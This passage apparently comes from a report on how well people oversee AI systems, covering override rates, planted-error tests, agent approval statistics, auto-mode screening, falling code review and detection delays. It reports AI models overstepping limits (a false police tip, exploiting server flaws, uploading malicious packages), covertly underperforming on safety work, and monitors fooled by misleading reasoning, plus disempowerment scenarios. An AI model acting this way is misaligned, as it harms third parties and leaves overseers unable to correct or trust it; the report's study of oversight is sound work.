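override rate = b × e + (1 − b) × f.

If reviewers never override a good order, the override rate is 1% both in a department where 1% of orders are bad and reviewers catch them all, and in one where 20% are bad and reviewers catch one in twenty of those.

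Appeals have a similar problem. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that the patients suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of claim denials were reversed on appeal. Social media posts have described the AI as having a 90% error rate, as Potter notes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026), but the reversal rate covers only denials that patients appealed. If 50 of 1,000 denied patients appeal and 45 win, anywhere from 4.5% to 99.5% of the denials could have been wrong, depending on how many of the 950 unappealed denials were wrong.

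The department can measure e directly by planting orders it knows to be bad, counting how many the reviewers reverse, and cancelling the rest before they reach a supplier. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to an X-ray. The bad orders should be spread across all orders, including those nobody examines, or the test will measure only d × o. They should also vary in size so the department can weight the result by money. Asking reviewers afterwards whether they had doubts about the bad orders they passed would help show whether they missed the problems or noticed them and didn't speak up.

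Such a test can overestimate e if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The system may also make mistakes that nobody thought to plant. As a second check, experienced buyers can make their own choices for a random sample of approved orders without seeing what the system chose. This is slow, but it gives an independent estimate of b and shows which mistakes got through.

This report proposes an e of 10% as a reasonable threshold for the point at which approval no longer affects outcomes. At that level, removing every reviewer would increase the number of bad decisions that stand by only about 11%, which a company might not notice among its ordinary ups and downs. The department can also test whether e is below the threshold by planting errors at random. If reviewers catch none of 29 planted errors, it can be 95% confident that e is below 10%. For the five purchasing reviewers,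 e is 1.7% when they choose orders at random and 31% when they start with the large ones.

### When the AI is usually right

A low override rate may only mean that the AI rarely makes mistakes. If a system is right 99.99% of the time, reviewers are right to agree with it almost always, and a company that forced them to disagree more often would get worse results. Similarly, a lender might reject nearly everyone with a poor SCHUFA score because the score predicts repayment well.

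This is a good reason not to treat a low override rate as evidence of lost control. It is a weaker defence when reviewers miss planted errors, because those errors are there however good the system is. An excellent system can have reviewers who wouldn't catch its mistakes, and the company then depends on the system staying good.

It may even make sense for the company to accept this. Suppose a bad order wastes its whole price, the reviewers start with the large orders, and each of the five costs $300 a day. If one order in 1,000 is bad, they save the company about $3,400 a day and cost $1,500. If the system improves and only one order in 10,000 is bad, they save about $340, and the company would do better without them. But if the company drops them and the system's target later drifts so that 5% of its orders are bad, the company loses about $168,000 a day that the reviewers would have saved.

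Keeping one reviewer would avoid most of this danger. At six minutes each, one person can examine 60 random orders a day, which gives an e of about 0.3%. If 5% of orders became bad, that person would have an 88% chance of noticing at least one on the first day. Previously, a bad order would have turned up in the sample about once every eight months, so even one should prompt the company to investigate. When e is below 10%, approval no longer stops individual mistakes, but the company could still detect and stop a general failure if somebody keeps checking orders and can suspend the system.

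It is hard to keep the reviewer alert through eight months of good orders. In the mammogram experiment, ten correct suggestions were enough to build trust before the wrong ones began. Planting an error every few days would give the reviewer something to find and would show the company whether the reviewer was still checking.

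## How closely people supervised AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Records of what agents did and when people stepped in are better evidence of supervision than company rules, and AI developers hold many of these records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sets. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending an email, made by customers' agents through the company's public API. This sample covers thousands of customers but only one action at a time. The second set comes from a single product, Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions.

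### Approvals and interruptions

At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

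The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of those for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Whatever the reason, people were less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are probably harder to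 spot.

The 73% could be too high or too low. Claude assigned the labels, and when the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, so the other 27% is more reliable. But a customer's staff might have reviewed the agent's work later, outside the API, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

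The sample also comes from one provider and counts actions rather than measuring their value. Software engineering made up nearly half the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests.

### Watching or looking away

Anthropic interprets the Claude Code figures as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. New users who approve each step have little need to interrupt, because Claude already stops for their approval. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's view, good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

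The same figures are also consistent with experienced users supervising agents less closely. If a newcomer's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 30, newcomers who interrupt 5% of turns interrupt 5 times per 1,000 actions, while experienced users who interrupt 9% of turns interrupt only 3 times. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely they supervise.

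Users supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude in only about 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns. That could be most of the turns that needed correction or more information, or very few of them.

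Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11% of all these stops were requests for approval or confirmation. Stopping to ask helps when Claude detects its own uncertainty, but it gives no protection when Claude is confident and wrong.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight needs. They connect this to the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less prepared to take over as the machine does more. This is a position paper, and part of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from developers' accounts of their own work. But it identifies a real difficulty with watching and stepping in, which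 requires close attention at rare moments after long periods when nothing went wrong. Those periods can be very long. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

In the survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 50.5% set guardrails in advance and 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. One interviewee felt that following an agent too closely would make them a maintainer of AI instead of someone who benefits from it. Guardrails, however, only work against dangers that somebody anticipated.

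### Software takes over the approvals

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode in which Claude Code no longer asks the user to approve most actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users accepted 93% of permission requests and suffered from approval fatigue, meaning they stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Some had switched the requests off altogether.

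In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A second model screens riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. This model receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It first makes a quick decision and reasons at length only about actions that look suspicious. If it blocks an action, Claude tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

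In early tests, the screening model blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it also let through about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic called auto mode an improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully.

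Few people seem to have been in that careful group. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a 97% approval rate. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Nearly all the commands may have been safe, so Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous one.

A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew was a coding study, but didn't tell them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

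Adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If the human and software checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

This is close to the planted-error test for e, except that every tester saw the dangerous command. The result, 13.6%, is just above this reference's proposed 10% threshold, and it falls below the threshold after 50 requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often subtler.

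Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

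Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans from 14 August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as a configuration for health data, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users who want to approve each action now have to opt to do so. Company rules may not yet reflect this change. Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, remarks in InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* that the AI now approves actions as well as taking them, while most governance documents still name a person as the approver.

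OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often when a separate agent reviews the requests. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions from internal use, Codex took 9,280 inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can do little damage. The reviewing agent approved all but seven of the other 720. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven, and the other three reached the user.

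Trębacz and colleagues warn that this arrangement doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, because it could make a harmful request look harmless. Christiano's second story depends on the same problem. The software reviewer seems much better than a tired person at catching ordinary mistakes.

### Who reviews the finished work

Unchecked steps matter less if somebody checks the result. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed changes per engineer within a year.

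The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of them. The total volume of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person other than the author | 89% | 68% |
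| A written comment from such a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Unreviewed work grew more than these percentages show, because the volume of changes also rose. At 89% coverage, 11 of every 100 changes had no human reviewer. At 68% coverage and 3.1 times the volume, about 99 of 310 had none. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

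The share of changes that undid earlier ones (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. Reverts don't reveal faults that nobody has found yet or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

We can also infer little about e from flat reverts. The automated reviewers may have caught as many faults as people used to. Or the human reviewers may never have caught many, in which case e was already low and the company lost little by reviewing less. It may also be that more faults got through and will surface later. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so others might have more trouble.

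Reviewers there did check AI-written code, but the problem was the total volume. Compared with the same author's other changes of similar size in the same month, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human review in another set of pull requests. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half from early 2024, both for changes written with AI and for those written without it. The share of non-AI changes that got a formal human review stayed at about 80%, and the share for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate dropped below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so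 AI explains at most part of why it is so low.

Review is rarer still in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted changes that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. The person who submitted a change may have checked it carefully, but that check was not independent because the same person had directed the agent.

### Agents outside coding

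Agents in other industries had less freedom, at least in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, including 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common of 26 fields. Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

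Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the objective. Another suggests how to fix a technical fault, and engineers carry out the repair. A third can read a company's systems and write bug reports but can't change anything.

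Human checking was also the most common way to evaluate the output. 74% of respondents to that question used it, though only 31 people answered. Some teams had a second model score its confidence in each answer, then sent the low-scoring answers to experts, along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

Builders limited their agents mainly because they couldn't make them reliable enough, so the limits may loosen as models improve. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could instead last as a deliberate design choice. Their data can't show which will happen, because they stopped collecting it in November 2025 and recruited largely through professional networks and AI events. The data also measures how often a person gets a chance to intervene, not how well that person uses it. An agent that stops after every five steps is under little control if its supervisor approves dangerous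 commands as readily as the paid testers did.

### Positions on the ladder

On the five-level ladder of authority, these deployments run from the bottom to the top.

| Deployment | Level | Evidence on e |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that only report or suggest | Informs or recommends | No measured catch rate |
| Claude Code with manual approval | Acts after approval | Testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and about 5% late in a session |
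| Claude Code with automatic approval and a user watching | Acts unless stopped | Interruptions in about 9% of turns, but no count of the mistakes missed |
| Auto mode and Codex's Auto-review | Nobody looks at most individual actions | Close to zero for those actions, since software does the checking |
| AI-written code that no colleague reviews | Nobody looks, unless the author does | Unknown, despite flat reverts |

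One job can involve several levels of supervision. An engineer may choose the project, reject the agent's first plan, let it run 200 commands without checking them and then approve the finished code without comment. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. People were still using their authority over what to build after they had mostly stopped using it over individual commands. Some users will have rejected plans because they changed their minds, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often people caught the agent's mistakes.

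Combining two of Anthropic's figures gives a rough ceiling on e for individual actions, though the calculation is this report's own. If people examined every API call that seemed to involve a human (73% of calls) and stopped 13.6% of the bad ones, as the testers did, e would be 0.73 × 0.136, or about 10%. The true value could be higher if customers reviewed work outside the API or took more care than the testers. It would be lower if "involvement" often meant only that a person had written the original request.

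Auto mode probably prevents more damage, but it pushes this value towards zero because e counts only what people catch. The unchecked share U therefore rises even as the agent's actions become safer. Users are better protected against everyday errors, but they depend more on the screening model and get less practice at noticing when it fails.

The largest gap in the evidence is how well people review finished work, where they still make many of the decisions that matter. Anthropic tested reviewers with dangerous commands, but neither He and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues planted faults in completed code, insurance approvals or financial reports to measure how many of them reviewers would catch. Evidence is also missing on how closely people supervised the 0.8% of actions that were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% figure is an average over all calls, so we can't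 tell from it how often a person checked such an email before the agent sent it.

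## Whether overseers can tell what AI systems are doing

A reviewer with plenty of time and a strong incentive to object to bad decisions still can't stop one that looks good. Opacity covers three problems: overseers may be unable to tell what an AI system did, why it did it, or whether the result is good. Suppose the purchasing department's system buys steel from an unusually expensive supplier. If it keeps no log, nobody may ever learn that it placed the order. If the log is complete, staff can see the order but may not know whether the system chose that supplier for its reliability or because of a flaw in its target. If they know that the system was acting on a forecast of a steel shortage in spring, they may still be unable to judge the forecast without asking another AI system.

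### Records, reasons and results

Better logs solve only the problem of missing records, which is the one that Critch's auditors face.

Christiano's story of correlated failure in *What failure looks like* depends on overseers not seeing AI systems' motives, because systems with the wrong motives behave well until a crisis. Testing can make this problem worse. Christiano points out that if people give more influence to systems that seem well-intentioned, seeming well-intentioned becomes the best strategy for any system that seeks influence.

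The measurable-goals scenario depends on people being unable to judge some results. Christiano contrasts increasing someone's wealth on paper with increasing their effective control over resources, and making them feel less uncertain with helping them know more. Overseers with a complete log could confirm the first result in each pair, but not the second.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, gradual disempowerment can happen even if overseers can tell what AI systems are doing, though any of these problems would make the drift toward disempowerment harder to reverse. The table lists a measure for each problem. We chose these measures ourselves.

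| What overseers lack | Story that uses it | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Records of what the system did | Critch, production web | Time from an action to its detection |
| The reasons for what it did | Christiano, correlated failure | Fraction of a developer's safety claims that an outside reviewer can confirm |
| A way to judge the result without another AI | Christiano, measurable goals | Fraction of AI output that only other AI checks, and how often human experts' judgements match outcomes that become known later |

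### How long an action goes unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

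A record is of little use to an overseer who doesn't know that an AI system produced it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip in the website's files, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it. Before that, they had no reason to look for it, and the sender had left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and other actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of its browsing tool. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying. Anthropic said the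 cases had "minimal real-world impact". It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Other problems took longer to find. In August 2026, Anthropic identified an incident from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its defences against chemical and biological misuse, a classifier program that screens for dangerous material. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another disclosure, a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

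Detection can also be almost immediate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. How quickly overseers detect a behaviour therefore seems to depend heavily on whether somebody anticipated it. For example, Anthropic had thought about Claude logging in to websites, but apparently not about it sending tips to the police.

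The purchasing department spends $10.95 million a day. If the system's target drifts so that 5% of that money goes on worthless orders, the department loses about $550,000 a day, or about $39 million if nobody notices for 72 days.

Average detection time makes oversight look better than it is, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found. It can also rise as oversight improves, since a company that searches its old records more thoroughly will discover older incidents. A fairer test would plant harmless but forbidden actions, then measure how long staff take to find them and how many they never find.

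### Complete records and disputed reasons

The January incident was one of four break-ins that Anthropic examined in an assessment published in September 2026. All four happened during security exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude actively worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run, and Anthropic had transcripts of Claude's actions and written reasoning.

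In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as close to operational failures. Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning, so the company concluded that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

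In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. To test whether Claude's stated belief that it was in a simulation explained the attack, the researchers edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from various points. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Claude acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the results of individual actions to separate copies of the model without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

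Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. But the company's analysis of Claude's internal activity only weakly suggested a mismatch with what Claude wrote, and the company found no definitive cause of the behavior in Claude's training.

In some ways these investigators had better evidence than anyone investigating a person, because they could rerun part of the model's work with one fact changed. The company that built the model also had every step on record, yet it gave one explanation in July and a different one in September. A customer whose agent did something similar would probably lack both the tools and the time to correct the first explanation.

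Misleading reasons can also fool software that monitors AI models. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which don't see Claude's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, although Anthropic tested them when it already knew what had gone wrong.

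### What an outside reviewer can confirm

If a developer can misread its own model, outsiders need some way to check the developer's conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue that the risk from misalignment is low. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat. A reviewer could sort the eight claims into those confirmed from evidence, those taken on trust and those rejected, then publish the fraction confirmed.

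METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

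The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Agreement with a conclusion is therefore a poor guide to how much a reviewer has confirmed. A reviewer who could verify only the claim about hidden capabilities would score one in eight on the proposed measure but might still endorse the conclusion. Similarly, METR (2026) agreed with an earlier report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. A staff survey in that report had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

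Limited capability is also the part of the argument most likely to stop being true. In 2025, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2025). By August 2026, it had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

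Capability tests are also becoming less informative. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. In behavioural tests, a model may notice that it is being tested, and its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR (2026) raised this problem in March, and Anthropic listed it among the limitations of its August report.

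More access helps the reviewer more than it helps the public. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations, but this is considerably better than having to trust the developer alone. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also taken part in a METR review, joining Anthropic in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

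### When only AI checks AI

After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar ones. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 working years to do the same. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

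Finding all four known serious incidents is only somewhat reassuring. Even if they were a random sample of all serious incidents, the result would be consistent with a catch rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic had already found them by other means. Incidents that look harmless to Claude could have escaped both the earlier searches and this one.

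Companies could record the fraction of AI output that only other AI checks. The review rates that He and colleagues found at their software company imply that, by April 2026, between 16% and 32% of changes had an AI review but no independent human one. The risk report contains a smaller example of AI review, in which Claude reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessment, though METR also reviewed the assessment.

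The fraction shows how much people depend on the checking system being both competent and honest. A high fraction isn't necessarily dangerous, since software caught far more of the planted commands in Anthropic's coding study than people did. But in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this.

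People could take over the checking only if their judgement is good enough. A company can test this by asking its experts to judge AI decisions before the outcomes are known, then comparing their judgements with the outcomes. The purchasing department, for example, could split some orders between the system's preferred supplier and the runner-up, and ask experienced buyers to predict which would perform better. If the buyers are right only half the time, they are doing no better than chance, so human review would add nothing, however long they spent on each order.

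The department would need about 200 such comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing buyers who are right 60% of the time from buyers who guess. With 10,000 orders a day, it could collect them quickly. A company that builds two factories a year would need a century to collect as many, and it would have to build each factory twice to make the comparison.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes rely on work they don't understand. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's central construction completely new.

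Nobody had to master that construction to know that the proof was correct, because it came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so a proof that passes is just as sound if it comes from a system people distrust as if a careful mathematician wrote it.

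People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, which takes expertise but is usually far less work than following the proof. OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined came out on 26 October. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit, a judgement about fairness that proof checkers don't make.

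### Why most decisions have no such checker

A proof checker works because mathematicians can write down exactly what counts as success, and because the check needs no information about the future. Few business decisions have both advantages. A purchasing department can verify that an order met the price limit and arrived within ten days, but when it places the order, it can't verify that the supplier will still be in business next year.

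Sometimes the outcome never becomes known. A lender learns whether the people it accepts repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. If its scoring system wrongly rejects a whole group of reliable borrowers, the repayment figures will still look excellent. The lender could find out by approving a random sample of applicants with poor scores, but it would have to accept some losses to do so.

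Public policy is even harder to evaluate, because a government that cuts a tax sees what happens afterwards but not what would have happened otherwise, and voters disagree about which results are good. Randomised trials help where officials can try a policy in some districts and not others, but they are slow, and nobody can use them to test decisions such as adopting a constitution or going to war.

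More checking software wouldn't solve the problem of a badly chosen target. Software that checked results only against the written target would report success even when the target was met without achieving its purpose. For example, it would confirm that complaints to the police had fallen when the police had merely suppressed them.

### Which sectors are closest to the threshold

A sector reaches the opacity threshold when people can no longer detect and correct a failing proxy. To make this measurable, this reference proposes placing the threshold where people would notice fewer than half of failing proxies within a year, using evidence that the AI system neither produced nor selected. Both numbers are arbitrary. A company could estimate where it stands relative to the threshold by running its system on old data with a slightly wrong target, mixing the resulting decisions with ordinary ones,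 and seeing whether staff notice.

No sector has published the results of such a test, so any ranking is a judgement. Formal mathematics is the furthest from the threshold. Routine purchasing is also far from it, since goods either arrive or don't, and a buyer can ask another supplier for a quote. Software is somewhat closer. Tests reveal wrong answers quickly, but code can pass every test for years while slowly becoming impossible to maintain. Lending is closer still, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

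Online advertising and content recommendation are probably the closest example among large commercial uses. Software already makes many of the choices and gets feedback from clicks and sales within seconds, but neither measures whether the customer is better off. This closely resembles Christiano's contrast between persuading people and helping them work out what is true.

Governments are the least able to judge results, but they are protected for now because they have handed over few decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how they could lose that protection. Representatives would still vote, but on recommendations from systems that nobody could understand, so "technical opacity" would defeat opposition without anyone having to suppress it. In the paper's simulations, safeguards such as registers of objections delay the irreversible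 loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years, but don't prevent it. These numbers come from a speculative model and are not forecasts.

On the available evidence, AI development may be the field closest to gradual disempowerment. Its overseers found serious incidents months late, revised their account of why one happened, relied on AI to read millions of transcripts and could not show an outside reviewer that misalignment was absent. They can still correct failures, though. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

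This ranking may also be unfair to AI developers, who have published a good deal about their own failures. An advertising system that had pursued the wrong target for eleven months might appear to be working well, and its owner would have little reason to look for a problem while sales were rising.

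## Whether delegated decisions can be taken back

A company can keep every formal right to switch off an AI system but lose revocability, the practical ability to take a decision back, if it has nothing to replace the system with. If the purchasing department's system were failing, the manager could cancel its password immediately, and nothing in the contract or the software would prevent it. But another 10,000 orders would be due the next day, and five reviewers who are used to checking orders would have to choose the suppliers themselves.

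### Four ways to lose the way back

People who stop making a decision may get worse at it, and new staff may never learn how. A drill in which staff work for a day without AI tests this directly, and the useful figures are how often drills are held and how the results change from one to the next. Aviation has for decades limited how long pilots can go without practice. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), US pilots are allowed to fly by sight without passengers after almost two years without flying, but to fly on instruments after only six months. The limits differ because the mental skills of instrument flying fade faster than hand-eye skills.

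Taking decisions back requires people and fallback systems as well as skill. Suppose a buyer needs 30 minutes to choose a supplier by hand and works six hours a day. The purchasing department would need 833 buyers to place all its orders, and it has five. If it can hire and train 40 a month, it would need about 21 months to restore full manual operation. But the 500 large orders account for 91% of the money, and 42 buyers could handle those, so the department could take back decisions about most of its spending in about a month. The time to restore manual operation is therefore most informative when a company calculates it separately for its most valuable decisions.

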